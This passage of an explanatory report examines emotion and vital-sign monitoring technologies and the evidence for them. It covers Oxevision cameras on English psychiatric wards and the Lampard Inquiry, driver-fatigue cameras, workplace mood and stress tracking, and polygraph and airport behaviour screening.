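Not all competitors followed. Amazon's face service still returns labels such as "happy", "angry" or "fear", each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. AWS's documentation page, *Emotion*, warns that the result is not a determination of anyone's "internal emotional state" and bars uses that would violate the EU's AI Act. Google Cloud's developer guide to face detection includes sample code that prints the likelihood of joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Cowen later founded Hume, which sells emotion analysis. McStay and Bakir write that the company acknowledges the limits of the science but still infers emotional states from outward signals. Hallmen and colleagues re-scored Hume's face model and found that it matched individual experts almost exactly as well as the experts matched each other (0.463 against 0.468).

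A company can also do without these services. The eleven models that Hallmen and colleagues tested are free to download, and the smaller ones run on an ordinary computer. Anyone can use them to judge whether a face looks angry, and no supplier can withdraw the feature.

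## What happened when camera monitoring entered psychiatric wards?

The pulse and breathing rate of a person lying still are the best-supported measurements that vendors claim to make from video. Oxevision, a camera system in patients' bedrooms on English psychiatric wards, started with those two measurements. Its maker, Oxehealth, now called LIO, grew out of engineering research at the University of Oxford. Mental health services first adopted the system about a decade ago, according to *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), a statement by Stop Oxevision, a campaign of current and former patients. Ward staff came to use the cameras for much more than vital signs, and in 2026 a public inquiry had to consider whether hospitals should stop using them.

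About half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used the system at some point, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Williamson (2026) reported in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* that around 40% of trusts were still using it in June 2026.

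### What the system does

Hutchinson and Woodward's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* describes an infrared camera near the ceiling in a corner of the bedroom. Infrared lets the camera film in the dark but gives a weaker pulse signal, so the reading depends more on the patient keeping still.

The system's original function is a spot check, in which a nurse picks a room on a screen or tablet, sees a clear picture of the patient for up to 15 seconds, and gets a pulse and a breathing rate. The software also tracks where the patient is and alerts staff if, for example, the patient leaves the bed at night or stays in the bathroom beyond a set time. The camera covers only the bedroom, so staff who get a bathroom alert know that the patient has been out of view for that long, but not what the patient is doing. The system also records activity and sleep. The documents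 on the Lampard Inquiry's *Hearing Day 54* (2026) page include a separate data protection assessment for the sleep module, written by Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust in the north of England.

In 2018 Oxehealth obtained European certification for measuring pulse and breathing by camera as a Class IIa medical device, a medium-risk category in which an outside body has to assess the maker's evidence. The FDA authorised the vital-signs software in 2021 for spot measurements on adults who are still. The authorisation excludes patients who need critical care or continuous monitoring of vital signs, and it rules out using the device as the only check on someone's physical health. Neither decision established that bathroom alerts prevent self-harm, so when a trust calls Oxevision a certified medical device, that is accurate for the pulse and breathing readings but is not evidence for the alerts.

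Two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers on the system for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex. They concluded that camera readings can match ward measurements under specific conditions, such as when the person is still, several measurements are available and their skin tone falls within a particular range. Tattoos can interfere with the readings. When a lawyer asked how well the system had performed on different skin tones in mental health settings, Christodoulou said she didn't know, because the researchers hadn't reported it.

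### From a spot check to general observation

Psychiatric nurses check some patients at set intervals and stay with others continuously (one-to-one observation). At night, nurses doing interval checks make sure the patient is breathing, often by opening a door or shining a torch. A camera can check breathing without waking the patient. Donnelly listed unbroken sleep among the possible benefits of fewer in-person checks, but added that patients who saw staff less often might feel neglected.

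Use of the camera then expanded in small steps, much as Koops describes function creep. Once staff could use it to confirm that a sleeping patient was breathing, they could also use it to confirm that a waking patient was in the room. Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant in Essex, told the inquiry that she used the system to carry out "level 2" observations, which generally means several checks an hour. Her only training was a demonstration by another assistant, and she did not recall receiving the trust's written procedure. Zoe Bunting, another member of staff, said nobody trained her before the pilot began.

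Use also expanded beyond the rules where those rules were narrow. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys limited the system to vital signs and alerts at night, but its monthly usage reports for 2024 showed that staff were also using it by day. A trust representative told the Lampard Inquiry that its data would no longer show this.

Dawn Low, who worked shifts on an Essex ward, recalled that the alerts made constant noise, which staff ignored. This is another form of the base-rate problem, because most people who set off an alert by spending a long time in the bathroom are washing. Suppose that 20 patients each set off three alerts a day. Staff would receive 1,800 in a month, and if only one signalled an emergency, they would learn from the other 1,799 that alerts rarely matter. They would then be tempted to mute the alerts, even though the system exists to catch the rare emergency.

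The maker presents Oxevision as an addition to standard care, and witnesses repeatedly told the inquiry that it should not replace one-to-one observation. Yet most of the predicted savings come from fewer hours of one-to-one observation. Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse who gave expert evidence, doubted that the system saved time. In her experience, a ward has to assign somebody to carry the device and answer its alerts, which adds work. She did credit it with showing staff what happens in bedrooms when they are not there, but questioned whether that was necessary.

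### Are wards with cameras safer?

A claim that camera monitoring reduces self-harm or falls needs evidence that patients come to less harm, and accurate pulse readings don't provide it. Donnelly and Christodoulou reviewed the main studies one by one.

| Study | Where | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2022 | One male psychiatric intensive care unit, 31 patients | 12 months before and 12 after | Fewer assaults, and fewer of the forced sedations linked to them |
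| Wright and Singh | Two dementia wards | 12 months before and 22 after | Fewer night-time falls and fewer trips to A&E |
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2024 | One male and one female ward, plus control wards | Before and after, against the controls | 44% relative fall in bedroom self-harm |
| Kekic and colleagues, 2026 | Wards in six trusts | Pooled incident reports from before and after | "Promising association" with fewer safety incidents |

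The first three come from a single trust, Coventry and Warwickshire. A before-and-after study can't separate the camera's effects from those of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as new staff or a different mix of patients. Wright and Singh found that the hours staff spent on enhanced observation fell by 71%, but the trust had changed its policy during the study, so they took the analysis no further.

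The 2024 study is stronger because it has control wards, and its headline figure, a 44% reduction in self-harm, depends heavily on them. The rate of self-harm fell by 22% on the wards with cameras, which was not statistically significant. It rose on the control wards by about 39%, as calculated from the two published percentages. If both groups had started at 100 incidents, the camera wards would have ended at 78 and the controls at 139, a difference of 44% relative to the controls. Chua and colleagues argued in a published response that comparing a fall on one ward with a rise on another exaggerates the benefit, and Christodoulou agreed that this was fair.

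The calculation is standard, and 44% is the right answer if the control wards show what would have happened without cameras. Ndebele and colleagues said they had matched the wards on patients, size and ways of working. But they did not assign the wards at random, and nobody has explained the rise. Donnelly thought the same pattern across many control wards would have been impressive, but with so few it could be chance.

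Pooling data from more trusts should reduce the effect of chance on the results. The 2026 paper by Kekic and colleagues covers self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquillisation (sedating a patient quickly with drugs). It extends a 2023 paper that the journal retracted because the authors who worked for Oxehealth had listed their employer in their affiliations but not in the conflict-of-interest section. The journal hides affiliations from its reviewers, so they could not have known about the connection. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

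The dispute over the newer paper concerns its method of combining results. According to Christodoulou, the method assumes that Oxevision has the same true effect everywhere and that trusts' results differ only by chance, and the authors did not formally test this. The assumption can determine the conclusion. Suppose one trust records a 40% fall in incidents and another records no change, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of five percentage points. An analyst who assumes a single true effect gets a fall of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 27%, which looks decisive. An analyst who lets the true effect vary between trusts also gets 20%, but with an interval from a 59% fall to a 19% rise.

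Kekic and colleagues published their figures by trust and by ward, so critics can check them. Stop Oxevision promotes a critique arguing that the analysis shows a statistically significant link with only one of the five safety measures. If that is right, the system could still help with the other four, since small studies often miss real effects, but there would be little support for a general claim that it makes wards safer. Kekic and colleagues claimed an association, not a cause, and called for studies with better controls.

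Few of these researchers asked patients anything. Dewa and colleagues did, in a qualitative study that interviewed patients and staff about their experience. Patient advisers helped shape the analysis, and the Oxford statisticians praised the advisers' involvement. Stop Oxevision lists a published response to the paper among its resources. Interviews can show what living under a camera is like and why some staff value it, but they can't establish whether fewer people get hurt.

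In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards. They judged the studies too different to pool and found insufficient evidence that the technology was improving safety or cutting costs. Nine of the 32 studies had declared conflicts of interest. In work for the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, the consultancy SQW described the evidence as polarised between organisations with a stake in the products and organisations campaigning against them. Donnelly and Christodoulou found "low to moderate support" that such systems improve some safety outcomes, with real doubt about the size and cause of any effect.

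Nobody has run a randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards. Fiona Scolding KC, for the company, suggested that such trials are hard to run in psychiatry because patient numbers are small, some patients can't give informed consent, and it is unethical to withhold a treatment known to work. Donnelly accepted that there would be challenges, but the ethical objection applies only when there is already compelling evidence of benefit, and she did not think there was. A trial could randomise whole wards, as Buckley and colleagues recommended in one of the papers that favoured the system.

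### The savings

All four economic studies that Donnelly and Christodoulou reviewed predicted savings, and all four had declared conflicts of interest. Oxehealth paid for the two by Malcolm and colleagues through a health economics consultancy in York. Each of these uses estimates from other studies to model what a ward would spend with and without the cameras.

The results depend mostly on the estimated change in one-to-one observation hours. For acute adult wards, the researchers assumed a 20% reduction, with a confidence interval from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase. When they left that estimate out, the saving disappeared. For psychiatric intensive care units, they assumed a 7% reduction, and the interval extended to a 41% increase. The predicted saving for an average unit was about £72,000 a year, or £1,140 without the change in one-to-one hours.

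The journal retracted the paper by Buckley and colleagues on 15 July 2026, eight days before the statisticians gave evidence. The editors cited poorly justified assumptions, inconsistent data sources and inadequate handling of competing interests, and the authors agreed to the retraction. The authors did not have access to some of the clinical data behind their model, and according to the paper's declaration, the company had a joint say in the decision to publish. Company funding is common in medical research, as Scolding pointed out and Donnelly accepted. Drug trials usually add protections, such as an analyst who doesn't know which group received the treatment, or an independent board that monitors the data.

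### Consent and privacy

A patient held in a psychiatric hospital under a legal order can't leave to avoid a camera, so their choice depends almost entirely on what the ward asks beforehand. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys uses an opt-out system, in which the camera runs unless the patient objects, and the clinical team can overrule the objection. A patient too ill to understand a poster about the camera is therefore treated as having agreed.

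One former patient told Novara Media (*NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, 2026) that she had "actively protested" and that staff told her she had no choice. Patients can hardly consent to being filmed if they don't know the device is a camera, and Hat Porter of Stop Oxevision criticised hospitals for describing it in vague terms, such as "optical sensor", and relying on posters to explain it.

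There is also a clinical objection. Sophie Alderman, 27, killed herself in an Essex hospital in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her room. Her illness included a fear of being spied on, and her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the camera had added to her daughter's paranoia. Smith also said there was no clear record that Alderman had understood the system or agreed to it.

In October 2025, Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety, answered "Possibly, yes" when asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy. She accepted that the platform might not suit everyone, but said it had played a critical part in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and had freed staff from paperwork. She counted 1,774 incidents in which it had helped staff respond to someone who could otherwise have come to serious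 harm, Hits Radio reports. That count depends on someone's judgement of what would have happened without the alert, and it leaves out emergencies that staff missed because they were relying on the screen.

Some clinicians support the system within limits. Chloe Cawston, who worked for the Essex trust, found it good for monitoring physical health and sleep, but agreed that it should not replace in-person checks. Her colleague Brian O'Donnell appeared to favour at least some use of it. Bunting thought it had minimal benefits, apart from making it harder for staff to write up observations after the event. Louise Borton, another Essex witness, gave similar evidence.

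In March 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which rules on complaints about the NHS, found failings in how the Essex trust had used Oxevision in the treatment of a patient known as Miss B. It told the trust to compensate her and change its policy. According to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), the trust's board then considered whether to pause the system or keep it with immediate controls. It moved to an opt-in rule, under which the camera stays off until a patient gives informed consent. If many patients refuse, the financial case for the system weakens, because the savings shrink while the licence fee may not.

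Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have also asked the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, to investigate whether the system collects and keeps patients' data lawfully.

### NHS guidance and the Lampard Inquiry

NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to trusts about the technology in 2023. After Stop Oxevision reviewed trusts' policies, NHS England followed up and referred ten trusts to the Care Quality Commission. In 2025 it published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, asking trusts to respect patients' rights and privacy, to seek consent, and not to treat technology as a substitute for care from staff. It left each trust to decide whether to buy the cameras, and trusts have decided differently. Leicestershire Partnership piloted Oxevision and rejected it, partly because it judged the evidence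 too weak and partly because it already had other technology for some of the same tasks. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys was still using the system in July 2026 while reviewing whether to keep it.

The Lampard Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Kate Lampard, covers the deaths of patients under Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023. Stop Oxevision gave evidence in May 2025, and the company and the Essex trust did so in October. That December, the campaign's lawyers asked the chair to recommend, ahead of her final report, that the Essex trust safely halt its use of the system in inpatient bedrooms within three months. She replied that she would seek more evidence first. Ward staff, two trusts outside Essex, Archibald and the Oxford statisticians provided much of that evidence in July 2026. Archibald recommended that trusts use the system only with a clinical justification and the patient's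 consent, that they log which staff look at the footage, and that national standards set the minimum response to an alert. She did not ask for a ban.

On 20 October 2026, Peter Mant KC, who represents more than 70 bereaved families, asked the Essex deaths inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision in psychiatric wards across England. He argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visits, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, which draws on the Guardian's account. Brenda Campbell KC, for other families, asked for an end to its use in bedrooms and wards. The inquiry heard that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while Oxevision was monitoring them. That figure can't show whether the system made deaths more or less likely without the number of patients monitored and the death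 rate on similar wards without cameras.

Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died in 2021 after staff muted the monitoring system's alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes, according to her family's lawyers. Suspending the system would have removed both the alerts and the temptation to rely on them, so the effect on safety would depend on whether staff went back to visiting patients' rooms. Several witnesses said the wards were already short of staff.

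At the start of October, Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* reported that Lampard had said she would make interim recommendations if she identified issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". Such recommendations would not legally bind trusts. No report of a decision on Oxevision had appeared by early December 2026.

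## How did monitoring of fatigue, stress and mood reach the workplace?

The strongest safety argument for filming workers applies to lorry drivers. A driver whose eyes have closed is in danger whatever the cause, so software can give a useful warning without inferring how the driver feels. Employers have also bought systems that try to infer feelings from phone calls, video interviews and webcams, but the evidence for those is much weaker.

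### Closed eyes in a lorry cab

Many in-cab cameras light the driver's face with infrared so that they work at night, and track the eyelids, head and direction of gaze. The software treats a long eye closure, or a high share of time with the eyes shut, as a sign of drowsiness. For Guardian, which the Australian company Seeing Machines sells to fleets, the threshold for a long closure is about 1.5 seconds. At 80 kilometres an hour, a lorry travels about 33 metres in that time.

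Pulse has been less useful. Some fatigue detectors take the pulse from face video, as in *Remote Photoplethysmography and Motion Tracking Convolutional Neural Network*, but pulse is hard to measure in a moving cab. In an Australian test, even a steering wheel with built-in heart sensors gave no heart-based fatigue alarms, although the driving had plainly got worse. Drivers kept moving their hands, and the wheel lost too much data.

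NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), a summary by an Australian motoring club, describes that test and a stronger one, a randomised trial with fleet drivers on public roads. Guardian's alarms were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events, 48% less hard braking and 34% less hard cornering. Crashes are too rare for a trial like this to compare. The braking figure is probably the best evidence of a safety benefit, since it doesn't rely on the camera to detect fatigue. Motoring clubs paid for the research, and the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles* lists a telecoms company, a haulier and a chicken producer among the participants.

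On a closed track, the camera system built into a Subaru did worse, detecting about 10% of severe driving lapses with a false alarm rate of 33%.

Fatigue alarms work better when the driver's company is alerted too. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) summarises a study of an Australian freight company's lorries between 2011 and 2015. At first, the cameras recorded without warning anyone. Then a sound and a vibrating seat alerted the driver, and fatigue events fell by 66%. In the last phase, the vendor's staff also checked a three-second clip of each event and told the company, which could advise the driver to rest or send a replacement. Fatigue events were then 94% lower than in the first phase.

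The study had no comparison group, and the company was running a fatigue programme at the same time, so the cameras may not account for all of the improvement. The results still leave employers with an awkward choice, because the most effective arrangement also gives them a record of each driver's lapses. There is good reason to have a person check the clip before reporting it to a manager, since a false report could lead to the driver losing a shift, whereas a false alarm in the cab only causes a needless buzz.

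Drivers have been fairly receptive. In *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a study for Australia's truck regulator, the NHVR, drivers and company participants called the technology a "game changer". Drivers in the randomised trial found Guardian less of a privacy worry but more of a hindrance than they had expected.

### What European vehicle rules require

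The European Commission attributes 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU to fatigue and 10% to 30% to distraction. In British police records, fatigue contributed to only 3.3% of fatal collisions and distraction to 6.4%, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025). The gap exists partly because police can't ask drivers who died whether they were falling asleep.

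Cars had fatigue warnings long before they had cameras facing the driver. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report for a British government agency, the first production system was Volvo's, which used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) follows that older approach to detecting drowsiness, while its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) base distraction detection on where the driver is looking.

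| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | July 2022 | July 2024 for new vehicle types, July 2026 for all new vehicles |
| What the system monitors | Mainly steering and lane position | The driver's gaze |
| When it must warn | When the driver reaches 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") | When the driver looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
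| Limits on data | No biometric information in normal operation; data stay in a closed loop | No identifying the driver; data stay in a closed loop |

The pass mark for drowsiness detection is low. A manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people, and one way to pass is to detect, on average, more than 40% of the occasions when a participant reaches the specified level of sleepiness, or 35% if the test takes place on an open road. Manufacturers must minimise errors, but the rules set no numerical limit on false alarms. The Commission wanted a standard that existing technology could meet, and described that technology as relatively immature.

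The law behind both systems has stricter privacy rules. It never allows third parties to access the data and requires the data to be deleted immediately after processing, which on a plain reading shuts out the driver's employer. Ismail (2026), in *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn’t Far Behind*, doubts that regulators will enforce this well and notes that carmakers have already shared customers' driving scores with data brokers. Other countries may adopt the distraction rule. In March 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted a regulation based on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

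These rules cover what a manufacturer builds into a new vehicle, not a camera that an employer adds later, although data protection law still applies. Guardian is one such add-on, and its monitoring centre notifies managers around the clock. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* describes a large logistics company whose cab cameras upload a six-second video of the driver's face whenever the software suspects fatigue. The software raises many false alarms, so many of the clips show drivers who were not tired. Researchers later trained a new detector on 25,000 clips from 4,851 vehicles, which would not have been available under a closed loop.

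### From drowsiness to attention and mood

A camera that can track a driver's eyelids already captures most of what other monitoring software needs. Software can score attention by the share of time the driver's eyes point in the right direction, classify emotion from the brows and the corners of the mouth, and, in good visible light, estimate pulse from changes in skin colour. A supplier can add any of these functions with a software update, and the driver would see no change in the camera.

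Vehicle regulators have also started to move in that direction. The distraction rule allows manufacturers to add warnings for "cognitive distraction", when a driver's eyes are on the road but their mind is elsewhere. Detecting this requires inferring the driver's mental state, whereas a camera can directly observe a driver looking down for 3.5 seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets July 2027 as the date for further requirements, which may cover cognitive distraction.

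Gaze is harder to interpret at a desk than in a car, because a driver has to watch the road but an office worker who looks away from the screen may be reading notes or thinking. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), an analysis of a bill to restrict such tools, reports that some workplaces judge attentiveness from eye movements, body shifts and facial expressions recorded by webcam. It names no employer that does so, which makes it difficult to tell how common the practice is or what happens to workers with low scores.

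The analysis describes SmartCap, a headband sold to mining companies that estimates fatigue from brainwaves. Its vendor markets it as a safety device that alerts the wearer, and tells customers that they own the data and can configure their own reports. A mining company could use those reports to redesign its night shifts or to identify the workers who tire soonest.

Some well-known examples involve less mood monitoring than they appear to. WeWork, the office-rental company, developed a prototype to judge moods from cameras in its buildings, but it gave high scores for uncomfortable smiles and the plan never took off, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, is a real product. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that it tracks whether cashiers neglect to say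 please and thank you. This is intrusive, but it requires only speech recognition and does not involve judging how the cashier feels.

### Call centres

Call centres already record their calls, so an employer can add voice analysis without installing sensors. Cogito, now part of the American software company Verint, supplied such a system to the insurers MetLife and Humana. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the Californian bill, told the Assembly committee that the system monitored whether agents sounded happy and receptive. The system gave agents suggestions during calls and gave supervisors a report showing who had received the most.

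The number of suggestions an agent receives depends on the callers as well as the agent. If the software makes a suggestion in 10% of routine calls and 30% of calls from angry customers, an agent who takes 50 routine calls gets five suggestions, while an equally skilled colleague who takes 50 calls from angry customers gets 15. A supervisor who compared the two totals would conclude that the second agent needed more coaching.

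Vendors argue that live coaching helps tired agents and improves service. There is some evidence that it improves service. MetLife told the *New York Times* in 2019 that customer satisfaction had risen by 13% since it began using the program. That is the company's own before-and-after figure, and it doesn't show whether the program helped agents.

### Stress scores in wellness programmes

Companies usually introduce stress monitoring as a benefit for staff. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists earbuds, headbands and chest straps that record signals such as heart-rate variability, and notes that researchers used a wristband from the Belgian institute imec to study stress at work in 2017. Face scans remove the need for a wearable device. Binah.ai, an Israeli company that markets its software for corporate wellness among other uses,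 offers a stress reading from a short video taken with the employee's own phone. If that reading relies on heart-rate variability, the large errors in camera measurements affect it too.

Wellness programmes commonly show each person their own score and give the employer only group averages. In a small team, averages can reveal one person's score. If four people have an average stress score of 40 and the average rises to 46 when Dana joins the programme, Dana's score is about 70, as long as the others' scores haven't changed much (5 × 46 − 4 × 40 = 70). A minimum group size helps, but it doesn't stop an employer from comparing the averages before and after someone joins.

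The European Commission's guidelines on the EU ban rule out general stress monitoring at work, even on medical grounds. Wolters Kluwer's article links this to how hard it is to separate an employer's interest in well-being from its interest in productivity.

### Job interviews and classrooms

HireVue, an American company, asked candidates to answer set questions on video, and its software scored them on their words, voice and facial movements. Large employers such as Unilever used the system to decide which applicants went forward. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission. The company announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, saying language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added significant value.

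HireVue's explanation concerns its own measure of success, which was how well the scores predicted job performance. The company kept the automated scoring and dropped the part that added least. Other vendors still offer what HireVue dropped. The Irish Times cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to read emotions from candidates' expressions and tone of voice.

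When emotion recognition software misjudges a job applicant in an interview, the mistake is especially hard to correct. Boyd and Andalibi (2023) warn in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* that the technology's failures can be invisible and still influence important decisions. If the software wrongly rates an applicant as unenthusiastic and a recruiter rejects her, the company never finds out how she would have done the job, so it can't tell from its records how many good applicants it turned away.

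Schools have tried similar systems. In 2018 Chinese media reported that Hangzhou No. 11 High School had installed classroom cameras that scanned pupils every 30 seconds, classified their expressions and behaviour, and alerted the teacher when someone seemed distracted. One pupil told reporters that they did not dare let their mind wander. During the pandemic, True Light College, a secondary school in Hong Kong, used a program called 4 Little Trees, which analysed pupils' faces through their webcams at home and sent reports to teachers. A still or attentive face does not show that a pupil has understood the lesson, which a teacher can check by asking a question.

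### Patents and products

Patent filings make emotion monitoring look more widespread than it is. The Irish Times reports that Microsoft has filed patents for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon for tracking emotions through the voice, and Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio. According to eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026), Meta's filing describes a wearable that would estimate its owner's emotional state from speech, laughter, sighs, daily activities and medication times. None of these filings shows that anyone has used the invention on staff, and most patents never become products. Meta told reporters that its patents often cover ideas that "may or may not be implemented".

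In 2020, Amazon launched the Halo, a consumer fitness band that used a microphone to analyse the wearer's tone of voice. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon removed the microphone from the next model after a public backlash and discontinued the line in 2023.

General figures on monitoring can mislead in the same way. The consulting firm Gartner estimates that nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor employees in some form, but that includes logging keystrokes and tracking locations, so the estimate doesn't measure how many try to read moods.

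### How workers respond

In a Pew Research Center survey in December 2022, 70% of Americans opposed employers using face recognition to analyse employees' expressions, and 9% were in favour. Nazanin Andalibi and other researchers at the University of Michigan surveyed 395 American adults about emotion AI at work, and 32% expected or had experienced no benefit to themselves. In 15 related interviews, workers described the technology as a deep violation of privacy, and some expected to manage their expressions to keep their feelings private.

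Sociologists call the management of feelings for pay emotional labour, and flight attendants and shop assistants did it long before software could score them. Studies of service workers link faking an expression with exhaustion. Monitoring could extend that strain to people who rarely meet customers, and could make workers worry about showing a blank face during a difficult task. Ellen Cushing, who wrote *The Atlantic*'s report, worries more about software that works than about software that fails, because software that works would leave employees with "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* quotes the remark.

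A weakness of both the surveys and the interviews is that many participants were judging a system they had not worked under. Experience eased the Australian drivers' worries about privacy, and it might do the same in an office. But the drivers got warnings that could save their lives, and they could see for themselves whether an alarm was right. An agent has no such way to check software that rates their voice as cold.

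Tech Brew concludes that AI monitoring at work is expanding before there is strong evidence that the tools improve work. Employers make a better argument for narrow uses. Business groups that opposed the Californian bill cited tools that detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, and inappropriate behaviour towards customers. A bystander could also confirm most of these events. In IBM's *The workplace learns to feel*, proponents make broader claims that are harder to test, suggesting that emotionally responsive AI could make teams more connected.

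Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told the newspaper that employers would meet less resistance if they involved workers in the decision. He also said that cameras tracking expressions could be useful as long as nobody used them for "negative feedback". Call-centre software that sends supervisors a list of the agents it corrected most often would probably not meet that condition.

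## What happened when airports and borders screened travellers for stress and deceit?

Airport and border agencies have tried to detect whether travellers are lying or mean to do harm, which no sensor records. Between 2003 and 2019, the United States and the European Union funded four programmes to do this. Nobody published sound evidence that any of them could identify dangerous travellers, and as of 2026 no border agency is publicly known to use such software for routine checks. The idea behind the programmes came from the polygraph, which has the same main statistical problem.

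### The polygraph

A polygraph records signals such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from changes in the signals whether the person is lying. US law stops most private employers from using it, but federal agencies test people who handle secrets. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a committee of the US National Academies, assessed whether that testing works.

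The committee drew on 57 studies, most of them laboratory experiments in which volunteers lied about a mock crime. It concluded that the polygraph can tell lies from truth about a specific event "well above chance, though well below perfection". It also thought the published accuracy figures were almost certainly too high. In field studies, for example, the test can influence the evidence that researchers later use to judge its accuracy. A suspect who fails and then confesses under pressure counts as a success for the polygraph, while an innocent person who fails and never confesses may not appear in the study.

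A better instrument would not remove the main difficulty, which is that fear of being disbelieved speeds up an honest person's heart as well as a liar's. The committee cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react much as liars are expected to. This matters at a border, where some travellers have good reason to expect suspicion. Liars, and trained spies most of all, also have reason to learn how to alter the signals the polygraph records, and every one of those signals can be altered with practice.

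### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Asking about one event is easier than screening, in which an examiner asks a whole workforce something like whether they have ever revealed a secret. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that if you pick one spy and one loyal employee at random, the spy will look more deceptive 90% of the time. The committee thought real polygraph screening was unlikely to be that accurate. The agency can choose how suspicious a chart has to look before someone fails.

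| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the threshold set to catch most spies, 80% of spies fail and so do 16% of loyal employees. Failing therefore raises the chance that someone is a spy about fivefold, but only from one in 1,000 to about one in 200. The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, while passing everybody without a test would be correct for 99.9%.

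The same test is much more useful to a detective who knows that one of five suspects is guilty. On average it would flag 0.8 guilty people and 0.64 innocent ones, so a flag would be right about 56% of the time. To do nearly as well with the 10,000 employees, the test would have to catch eight spies while flagging only about eight loyal people, which is 1/200 as many false alarms as in the example.

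Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for the people who screen positive. The committee knew of no such test to follow the polygraph. It thought that screening might still deter spies or prompt admissions, as long as people believed the polygraph worked. It advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

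### SPOT: officers watching for nerves

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in October 2003. The programme used officers instead of sensors to watch the queue for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers gave points for each sign and pulled aside anyone who passed a set total. An officer then searched the passenger and made casual conversation for about 13 minutes on average. Officers referred passengers to the police if they gained enough further points or turned out to have something like a forged document.

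The best argument for SPOT is that officers can check for a bomb by opening the bag, so a passenger flagged by mistake loses minutes rather than a career. The argument holds only if officers choose passengers better than random selection would.

The method drew partly on the work of Paul Ekman, who said in *Airport security* (Weinberger, 2010) that he had taught about 1,000 TSA screeners. Ekman claimed that a trained observer could detect deception with 70% accuracy from the face alone, and with nearly 100% accuracy by also considering gestures and body movements. Two polygraph researchers, Charles Honts and David Raskin, said they could not replicate his results. Ekman replied that they had asked the wrong type of question, and they answered that he had supplied the training and materials himself.

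For its report *Aviation Security* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined reviews covering more than 400 studies. People who judged lies from behaviour were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mark Frank, who worked with Ekman, reasonably objects that many of these experiments used students telling lies that hardly mattered. But Ekman also rejects tests in which actors try to get through security, because an actor doesn't feel what a terrorist feels. Real terrorists are far too rare to test on, so if both objections stand, there is almost no practical way to find out whether the method works.

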